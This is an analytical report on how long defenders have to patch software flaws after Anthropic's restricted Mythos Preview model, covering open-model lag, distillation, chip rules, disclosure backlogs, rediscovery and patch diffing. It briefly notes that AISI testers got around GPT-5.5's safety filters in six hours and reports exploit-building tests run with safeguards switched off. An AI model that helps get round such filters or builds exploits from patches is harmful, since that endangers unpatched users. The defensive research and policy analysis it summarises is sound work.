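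Ten attempts per network are too few to say which model is better. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, and one that succeeds in two could have a rate from 3 to 56 percent. The networks also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the first two contained a route that AISI had planted.

AISI did not test how well the models build exploits, the skill on which Kimi K3 had been far behind in July. Moonshot deliberately weakened that skill in K3.1 Pro before release, so the model may not match Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, even though it reached parity on the networks. But it reached that parity despite the weakening. A successful run cost about 42 dollars.

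The leading closed models had improved in the meantime. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. AISI expects open models to reach that level during 2027.

### Why the estimates differ

The lag depends heavily on the kind of task, and researchers disagree about whether it is longer or shorter for security. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on security than on other tasks. Epoch AI found the reverse for open models in general, with a lag of about four months overall and six to seven on security. The results may differ partly because the two organisations used different models and tests. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure of general ability but far behind on ExploitBench, which shows that general ability is a poor guide to exploit building. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning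 test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture under construction.

Token limits can also change a result, because a model that works slowly but steadily scores poorly under a low limit and may catch up under a higher one. To check for this, AISI repeated the comparison on a larger set of 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens for each, twenty times the original limit. The open models still matched the same closed ones. AISI has not described a similar check for its simulated networks, where the limit of 100 million tokens may have mattered more.

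Testers also differ in *elicitation*, the effort they put into getting a model's best performance, such as by trying different instructions or giving it better tools. AISI did little of this for the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Attackers have months to find the best way of using a model, so the lag for them may be shorter than the lag measured in a first test.

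Public benchmarks can bias the result in the other direction. Anyone can see their questions, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and get a score that overstates the model's ability. AISI avoids much of this problem by keeping its tasks private.

A closed developer usually has a working model for some time before anyone outside can use it, so the gap between the best private model and the best downloadable one is larger than the published lags suggest. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. This matters less for the patching window, because defenders outside the company can't use a private model to find flaws.

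#### From a lag to the window for Mythos Preview

The window $L$ for Mythos Preview opened on 7 April 2026. When it closed depends on which open model counts as comparable.

GLM-5.3 is the earliest candidate for catching up with Mythos in hacking ability. On 30 September, Ahmed (2026) reported Anthropic's view that it had done so, in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic has a stake in the question, but in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) also names GLM-5.3 as the model that crossed the threshold, despite thinking that much of the alarm about open models was exaggerated. Its weights were public by the end of September, which gives a window of less than six months for patching.

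GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so on that evidence open models had not yet caught up. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5. Its weights came out on 4 November, 211 days after the start of Project Glasswing. Epoch AI found Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview on security benchmarks, so an open model could have matched Mythos Preview before that date. Seven months is therefore close to an upper limit on the time for patching, unless catching up means being able to build exploits, which AISI did not test in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

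### The next closed rival

Other closed developers catch up much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two attempts out of ten, against three for Mythos Preview (summarised in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). GPT-5.5 did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, short puzzles in which the model has to break into a program and retrieve hidden text.

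Anthropic soon pulled ahead again. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that it solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the second network, Cooling Tower, in three. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by three points on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, a small difference on a scale where some scores are based on a handful of tests.

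A rival nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, although Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend. A lead over the trend measures how early a model is compared with past progress, so it is a poor guide to what competitors are about to finish. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 well under way when Anthropic made its announcement, because nobody trains and tests a frontier model in 16 days.

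OpenAI could enforce safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the model did not close the patching window, but it did weaken Anthropic's control over the capability. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI sold a similar model to the public, with filters that AISI's experts got around in six hours. Each additional closed frontier model also gives thieves another set of weights to steal and distillers another source of outputs to train on. Restricting a model therefore achieves less if competitors at the same level don't restrict theirs.

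### Falling costs

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a general theory of why other developers catch up. Chips provide the same computing power for less money over time, and better algorithms need less computing power for the same result. Together these trends reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance.

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two consequences. Through the *access effect*, more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability. Through the *performance effect*, every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money. The leaders can therefore stay ahead while the abilities they had last year spread to everyone else. The measurements for 2026 fit this pattern, with open models improving quickly but remaining several months behind.

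The access effect can be put into a simple formula. If training a model to some level costs $C$ today, the cost falls by a factor $f$ each year, and a follower can spend $B$, the follower can afford it after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln f}\ \text{years}$$

Suppose the leader spent a billion dollars, the follower has 100 million, and the cost of matching the leader's model falls by two-thirds each year. The follower then has to wait about 2.1 years. Real lags are far shorter, so either followers have more money than this or something besides falling cost is helping them.

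The cost of using AI has fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Over five months that works out at

$$13^{5/12} \approx 2.9$$

A result that costs 100 dollars with a new closed model would therefore cost about 34 dollars five months later.

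AISI's price comparison allows a rough check of Epoch AI's rate on hacking tasks. It covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a 2.5-fold fall over 131 days, which is almost exactly what Epoch AI's rate implies. But Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro only $0.28, a 45-fold fall over about five months. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and a company may sell its model below cost or at a large profit.

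Epoch AI's figure is an average over benchmarks, and individual benchmarks can differ widely from it. The cost of scoring 75 percent on one test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen less than 50-fold. The fall in the cost of a given level of hacking ability could be just as far from the average, in either direction.

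The average also leaves out scores that no cheaper model has reached yet. In July, Kimi K3 failed to build a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws on ExploitBench. A low price per attempt does not help an attacker until an open model can do the task. Developers mostly compete for customers who want help with coding and office work, so they have less reason to make hacking cheaper, except where it uses the same skills.

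Attackers also need hardware that can run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), far too many for a home computer. An attacker can rent suitable machines or pay a hosting company, but this costs money and may leave a trail. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The window for patching may therefore be several months longer against an attacker who will only use a home computer than against one who can rent.

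### Further training on an existing base

A developer can catch up without starting from scratch. Training a large model has two main stages. The developer first trains a *base model* on a huge amount of text, which is usually the most expensive stage. In the second stage, *post-training*, the developer teaches the base model to follow instructions and solve problems. This is often done by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

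Better post-training alone can greatly improve a model's hacking skill. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had not trained a new base model. GLM-5.3 thus overtook Kimi K3, which had looked well ahead of Z.ai's models in July.

Moonshot did much the same. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot used much more computing power for reinforcement learning than before and spread it over hundreds of kinds of task. K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3. In that time, Moonshot's best model went from significantly below the frontier to matching where the frontier had been in June.

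As a result, a measured lag quickly goes out of date. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was right about the model it tested, but a defender who inferred from it that the wait would be long would have had a little over three months before the weights of K3.1 Pro appeared. Reinforcement learning also suits hacking unusually well because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit worked, so the developer can generate many practice tasks without paying experts to grade the answers.

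Once a base model's weights are public, other groups can also do this further training. They need far less computing power than the original developer did. Toner's warning that a new technique might close the window without any new release applies here, because the technique could improve a model that people downloaded months before.

### How much distillation explains

US officials believe distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed US official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese AI development told Reuters it was one factor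 among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at building exploits, which seems to fit the American view. The Decoder suggested that this may be because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a company that collected Claude's answers would get plenty of good code but few exploits. A model trained on those answers would copy Claude's general ability without its skill at attacks. The American models did so well in the government tests partly because the testers had switched the filters off, which a distiller can't do.

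The results later in the year fit less well. Within months GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro made large gains in hacking, while the filters on the best closed models remained in place. Z.ai and Moonshot could hardly have copied those gains from a restricted model like Mythos Preview. Moonshot's extra reinforcement learning is a more obvious cause. If so, Kimi K3 may have been weak in July because Moonshot had not yet trained it much on hacking tasks.

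Neither set of results settles the matter. Hacking skill can grow out of general coding ability, as it did in Mythos Preview. A company distilling another model could start with harmless coding answers that no filter would block, then use reinforcement learning to turn the general skill into an ability to write exploits. Its progress would then depend on both distillation and its own work, so it would make little sense to credit only one.

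If Chinese developers catch up mainly through distillation, American developers can themselves give defenders more time to patch by detecting fake accounts and keeping their strongest models from the public for longer. Filters that block attackers would also keep dangerous answers out of competitors' training data. If Chinese developers mostly rely on their own training, these measures would gain defenders little time, and access to chips would matter more.

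### Access to chips

Training and post-training both need large numbers of advanced chips, and most of these are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. The United States restricts exports of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere.

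To limit this, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all such access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

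Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose an open developer is always four months behind on the day it publishes a model, and closed models improve steadily. With a release every six months, its lag grows from four months to ten before the next model brings it back to four, so the average is seven. With one release a year, the lag grows from four months to sixteen, and the average is ten. A chip shortage would probably also make each new model weaker, which would lengthen the lag further.

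The rule came too late to affect any of the measured lags, including those for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were already public. Its effect depends on how many licences the government grants and whether companies find ways around it. Training an existing model further takes fewer chips than training a new base model, so Chinese developers could use the chips they have to improve models like Kimi K3, as they did successfully in 2026.

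The rule also doesn't apply to American companies that publish weights. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which Raschka found to be 175 days behind the frontier on general ability. Two days later Ergo was 177 days behind, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Without Chinese open releases, the best open model would have been about six months behind instead of three. On this measure, stopping those releases completely would have gained defenders at most 84 days, unless Amazon had relied on Chinese models or published research to build Ergo.

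## From finding a flaw to protecting users

The patching window for Mythos Preview lasted at most about seven months. In that time, a flaw had to go through six steps before users were safe from it, and different people are responsible for most of those steps.

| Step | Who does it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An AI model, run by its developer, a security firm or the software's owner | The computing budget |
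| Verification | Security engineers, who reproduce the flaw and rate its severity | The number of trained reviewers |
| Private report | The finder or a security firm | How many reports maintainers can take in |
| Fix | The software's maintainers, often volunteers | The time to design and test a change |
| Release | The maintainers, then companies that build the software into products | Release schedules |
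| Installation | Whoever runs the software | Testing, downtime and forgotten machines |

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The model built an exploit that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so an attacker could have put up a fake bank site that looked genuine. A patch now exists, but manufacturers still have to build it into updates for their devices.

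AI speeds up the first of these steps, finding a flaw, far more than the others. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to be limited by how hard it was to find flaws, and is now limited by the work of checking, reporting and patching them.

### Flaws in open-source software

By 22 May 2026, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 suspected flaws. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. Reviewers, most of them at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported about 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

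These groups are not strictly nested, because some maintainers ask for reports straight away, without the outside check. Of the 530 flaws reported, 175 went out with only the model's own severity rating. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the flaws they knew about, or 14 percent. Dividing 75 by 6,202 would give a misleading fix rate of 1 percent, since nobody had told maintainers about most of the rest.

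Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can only include flaws patched in the first six weeks, so it leaves out slower fixes.

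By November, the 90-day period had ended for every flaw in the May figures. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic's dashboard gives the later totals.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
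| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, and the number of patches by about three. At that pace maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 reports that had no known patch on 2 November, even if no new ones arrived. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are false alarms and some fixes go unannounced. Still, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, only about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch.

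Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted even fewer. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was 15 more than in September, while the number of suspected flaws had grown by nearly 12,000. The ledger reveals a flaw's identity only after its disclosure period ends, which may explain why it has fewer fixes than the dashboard's 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the critique with the dashboard and judged it partly sound and partly a misreading. Even by Anthropic's own count, far fewer flaws have been patched than reported.

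Z.ai built up a similar backlog. By 14 August 2026 its ledger of flaws listed 2,436 findings, of which it had disclosed 53, about 2 percent. Anthropic had reported 7 percent of its suspected flaws by May and 13 percent by November, although the two companies may not count findings in the same way. Z.ai also had less time to catch up, because the weights of its model GLM-5.3 were public less than seven weeks after 14 August. Anyone who downloaded them could use the model to search the same software for flaws.

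### Flaws in companies' own software

Project Glasswing's partners mostly worked on code they controlled. Within a month, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

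A company can fix its own code without first convincing a volunteer that the flaw is real. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, most of which had been found by the stronger, restricted model. The flaws in the customers' code may have been easier to fix, but who owns the code seems to matter a great deal.

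The expansion in June brought the total to about 200 organisations. According to Anthropic, the new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and hardware companies. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It planned to shift its help gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

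By October Anthropic was reporting much larger totals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives at least 129,000 verified flaws from Project Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scanning between April and October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic based the figures on a survey of some of its partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The figures count flaws found and don't show how many the partners fixed.

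Outsiders can't check most of this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it odd that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". Anthropic withholds them because attackers could use the details of unpatched flaws. Cornelißen points out that a company like Microsoft or Cisco can also find a flaw in its own products and patch it quietly, so the fix never appears in Anthropic's ledger.

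Public records suggest that large companies were dealing with many more flaws. Epoch AI counted *CVEs*, the standard public identifiers for known flaws, at 21 notable organisations. CVEs rated high or critical in severity were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Companies usually publish a CVE around the time they release the fix, so this rise is better evidence of repairs than a count of suspected flaws would be. The 12 percent figure for open-source software is probably far too pessimistic for the partners' own products.

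### Who checks the reports

By 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, and human reviewers had checked only about 6,000. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports directly to projects that sign up, without waiting for human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

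Sending a report without an independent check gets it to the maintainer sooner but leaves the maintainer to check it. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers this way.

Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analysed 34 of them by 6 November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still awaited a verdict.

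Garrity contrasts this with Anthropic's figure that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real. The two numbers measure different things, because Anthropic's covers only findings that outside firms reviewed and counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Developers have also searched curl unusually thoroughly. If a model raises the same number of false alarms in every project, they will make up a larger share of its reports where few real flaws remain. Curl's results are therefore probably worse than most projects', but 94.2 percent still overstates the share of reports that lead to useful repairs.

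OpenAI took a different approach in Patch the Planet, part of its Daybreak programme, by pairing its models with engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), an engineer reproduces each finding, checks it against the project's own definition of a security problem, removes duplicates and reassesses the severity before a maintainer sees it. The engineers also write and test patches, while the maintainers decide what to adopt and how to publish it.

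Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week this produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects. Maintainers had already fixed 19 of the 51 issues, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Patch the Planet to strengthen open-source software security*, which is a better rate than Anthropic had achieved in six weeks. But 19 projects is far fewer than the 281 that Anthropic had contacted by May. Trail of Bits put its entire security research organisation on the programme, so it can grow only as fast as it finds more engineers.

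Some of the engineers' preparation did become much faster. In less than a day, they used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a laboratory for *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Trail of Bits estimated that this ordinarily takes at least several weeks. But the laboratory produces more findings, which someone still has to review.

Money can pay for some of the missing work. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security, including patching. Credits buy computing, which helps most with discovery and drafting patches, so the fund will relieve maintainers only if its recipients also supply reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes a way to share the model's results without sharing the model. Business customers could have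 Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but could not ask it to write an exploit. A person has to approve every fix.

### Release and installation

Attackers can work backwards from a published patch to the flaw, which makes a long patch gap dangerous. Organisations often test an update before installing it, because a faulty update can stop their systems. As AI finds more flaws, organisations have more updates to test. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

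Organisations seem to be taking longer to install patches. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The median time to fully resolve a flaw in the catalogue has risen from 32 days to 43, according to Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute. The magazine that published Poireault's article also reported that Moody's found exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Exploited flaws should be among the most urgent, so organisations may well take longer to patch flaws that nobody has yet exploited.

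If a flaw takes two weeks to patch and the patch takes another 43 days to install, the whole repair takes 57 days from the day the maintainer gets the report. That is about a quarter of the longest plausible window for Mythos Preview, so the repair can fit comfortably if someone reports the flaw promptly, but not if the flaw first waits five months for review. For many open-source flaws, the wait for a reviewer or a maintainer probably determines whether the repair comes in time.

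### How much the restricted model added

Project Glasswing combined a stronger model with far more spending on searching for flaws, and OpenAI's Daybreak added to that spending. Epoch AI therefore doubts that the surge in discoveries proves that models have become much better at finding flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely.

Curl gives this doubt some support. Its developers had already scanned the code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview first searched it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But if the developers had fixed most of the flaws with the help of those tools, even a much better model would have had little left to find.

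Two companies tested the question more directly by trying other models on some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes both studies. The security company AISLE asked a range of models to examine the relevant pieces of code. All eight models it tried on a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD found it. One was GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

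Results on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw were more mixed. The open model GPT-OSS-120b worked out the published attack in a single run and produced almost the same patch that OpenBSD's developers had adopted. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

However, AISLE had already chosen the code, whereas a person or model searching an operating system has to find the faulty function among millions of lines. AISLE's test therefore shows that small models can recognise these flaws when shown the relevant code, but not that they could have discovered them.

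The models also had trouble recognising safe code. When AISLE gave them the repaired FreeBSD function, only GPT-OSS-120b and, to a limited extent, Qwen3 32B classified it as safe. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave false reasons why it was still vulnerable in every run. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a model that caught all ten but also flagged a tenth of the sound functions would raise 999 false alarms, so reviewers would have to go through about 100 reports for each real flaw.

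AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, thinks this supports his view that the system around the model matters most. Such a system, often called a *harness*, chooses which code to examine, runs the model repeatedly and tests its answers. With a harness, a small model could search widely while other parts of the system filter out its mistakes. That may well work, but the test on selected code did not cover this approach.

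Vidoc Security came somewhat closer to a realistic search by pairing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an open coding agent. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Both models found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan every time. On wolfSSL, they found the right part of the code but misunderstood the cryptographic rule it broke. Scanning each file cost less than 30 dollars. Aspen Digital mentions a similar result by Niels Provos, who used a harness with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to replicate findings from restricted models.

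Given the replications, defenders probably did not need Mythos Preview to find most of the publicised flaws. It had a clearer lead in building exploits, which also helps with verification because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in searching for flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

Those advantages matter because reviewers are scarce. A team that can check 1,000 reports a month would confirm 450 real flaws if 45 percent of the model's reports were right, and 900 if 90 percent were. A restricted model can therefore speed up repairs even when cheaper models could have found the same flaws, as long as maintainers can handle the extra reports.

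If ordinary models can find most of the flaws, attackers can use those models too. Restricting Mythos Preview would then have done more to keep attackers from building exploits than from finding flaws.

### Whether attackers would have found the same flaws

Fixing a flaw protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that this may happen less often than people assume. If a program has very many flaws and each searcher finds a different few, fixing one hardly reduces the number left for an attacker. Meanwhile, maintainers have to write the patch, users have to install it, and those who are slow to do so become easier targets once the flaw is public. Rescorla looked in public records for signs that programs were running out of flaws as people fixed them, and found no clear evidence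 of this.

His argument depends on how often two searchers find the same flaw. Two studies tried to measure this in 2017, when people did most of the searching. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that had been unknown to the public. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of such flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used more than 4,300 flaws from browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and put the figure at 15 to 20 percent.

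The difference probably comes partly from the data. The exploits RAND studied belonged to people who wanted to keep the flaws secret and had reason to prefer ones that others would miss. Herr, Schneier and Morris used flaws from popular software, where many people were looking for bugs to report. Both figures are too low to suggest that defenders would remove most of the flaws attackers find.

#### A worked example

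Suppose a set of programs contains 1,000 flaws. Defenders find half of them and fix 60 percent of those, or 300 flaws. Attackers also find half of the original 1,000.

If the two sides find flaws independently, defenders have also found half of the attackers' 500 flaws. Defenders have fixed 60 percent of those 250, or 150, so attackers can still use 350. If both sides find the same 500 flaws, all 300 flaws that defenders have fixed are ones the attackers had found, and attackers can still use only 200.

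More generally, if attackers find $A$ flaws, defenders also find a share $r$ of them, and defenders fix a share $f$ of what they find, the number left to attackers is

$$A(1 - rf)$$

The table applies this formula to different amounts of overlap, using the 60 percent repair rate and a rate of 12 percent, which is roughly the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that had a known patch in November. The first two rows use RAND's rediscovery rate and the upper estimate by Herr, Schneier and Morris as rough values of $r$.

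| Share of attackers' flaws that defenders also find | Left if defenders fix 60% | Left if defenders fix 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 483 | 497 |
| 20% | 440 | 488 |
| 50% (independent finds) | 350 | 470 |
| 100% (the same finds) | 200 | 440 |

If defenders fix 12 percent of the flaws they find, attackers can still use most of theirs, even if both sides find exactly the same ones. More overlap between what the two sides find helps defenders little unless they also fix a large share of those flaws.

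The total number of remaining flaws can also make the defenders' position look better than it is, because an attacker may need only one usable flaw to break into a program. If the flaws are spread randomly across 100 programs, about three programs would have no usable flaws when 350 remain, and about 13 would have none when 200 remain. But attackers often have to combine several flaws to break into a modern browser, and repairing any one of them can stop the attack.

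#### Overlap between AI models

AI could make rediscovery much more common than it was in 2017. An attacker who runs a model similar to the defenders' on the same code may well find the same mistakes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex flagged patterns matching four of six flaws in the network program dnsmasq that later received CVE numbers and fixes.

A case from a hacking competition supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, which OpenAI attributes to the patch. If so, several teams were probably relying on the same flaw, and one patch blocked most of their attacks. This is only one case, and OpenAI has an interest in telling it.

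Anthropic's ledger marks more than 1,650 entries as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. VulnCheck took the duplicates as a sign that others had found the flaws first, but they don't show how often outsiders find the same flaws. They do suggest that Claude models often find the same flaws repeatedly, and an attacker with a copy of a similar model might find them too.

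Different models find the same flaws less reliably. In Vidoc's test, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in every run, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. An attacker who uses a different model, or a better harness, may therefore find flaws that defenders missed. The overlap probably varies a lot between programs and kinds of flaw, and nobody has measured it for AI models on the scale of the 2017 studies.

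When overlap is high, an attacker with a comparable open model is likely to find the same flaws that Anthropic had reported. This makes each completed patch more valuable, but it also increases the danger from reported flaws that maintainers had not yet patched.

Defenders can also fix software without finding the same flaw as the attacker. OpenAI and Trail of Bits built a system that takes old, publicly known flaws and searches other software for similar mistakes. Anthropic suggests using AI to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common memory errors, which would remove flaws that neither side has found. Developers can also check new code before they release it. OpenAI's researchers found three exploitable flaws that Google's developers had just introduced in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the developers fixed them within days.

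## How a published fix can help attackers

Attackers can learn from every patch that Project Glasswing produces. For example, a programmer who read OpenBSD's patch for its 27-year-old flaw could infer what older versions failed to check, and then attack any machine that had not yet installed the update.

Comparing the old and new versions of a program to find what a patch changed is called *patch diffing*. With open-source software, an attacker can see which lines changed. With closed software such as Windows, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which lack variable names and other hints about what the code does. Both methods narrow the search from millions of lines to a few functions.

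Patch diffing used to be slow work for specialists, which gave users time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. The WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix in 2017. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. When the security firm Mandiant studied 25 patched flaws in 2020, 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

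### A shorter race inside the patching window

The patch gap often has two parts. Open-source developers usually add a fix to their public code some time before they release an update that contains it, and users then take time to install the update. Attackers can work from the fix during both periods.

Let $G$ be the patch gap for a particular machine, and $E$ the time an attacker needs to turn the visible fix into a working exploit. The attacker can then use the exploit on that machine for

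$$\max(0,\; G - E)$$

If a machine gets the fix 19 days after it is published, an attacker who needs 30 days to develop an exploit from the fix is too late, but one who needs two days has 17 days to attack.

Every fix starts a new race of this kind, which can begin long before the patching window closes. Because the defenders have already found the flaw, an attacker may be able to use a model that is worse than Mythos Preview at finding flaws, as long as it can understand the fix and build an exploit. Defenders who use their head start to publish hundreds of patches therefore also point attackers to hundreds of flaws, and they gain an advantage only if users install the patches quickly.

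### Mythos Preview on Firefox and Windows fixes

In June 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured $E$ for its own models. Xiao and colleagues took 18 security fixes, all public for at least 90 days, for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. For each fix, the model got the changed code, the severity rating, and the versions of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not see the private bug report. It first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, to show that it had found the right flaw. It then had to build an exploit that read a secret from a file JavaScript should not be able to reach.

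The Windows test used 21 flaws in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Each model had to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine, without seeing any source code. In both tests, each model had three attempts at each flaw, with its safeguards off.

| Task | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's JavaScript engine | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
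| Build a working Firefox exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Crash Windows | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Take full control of Windows | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

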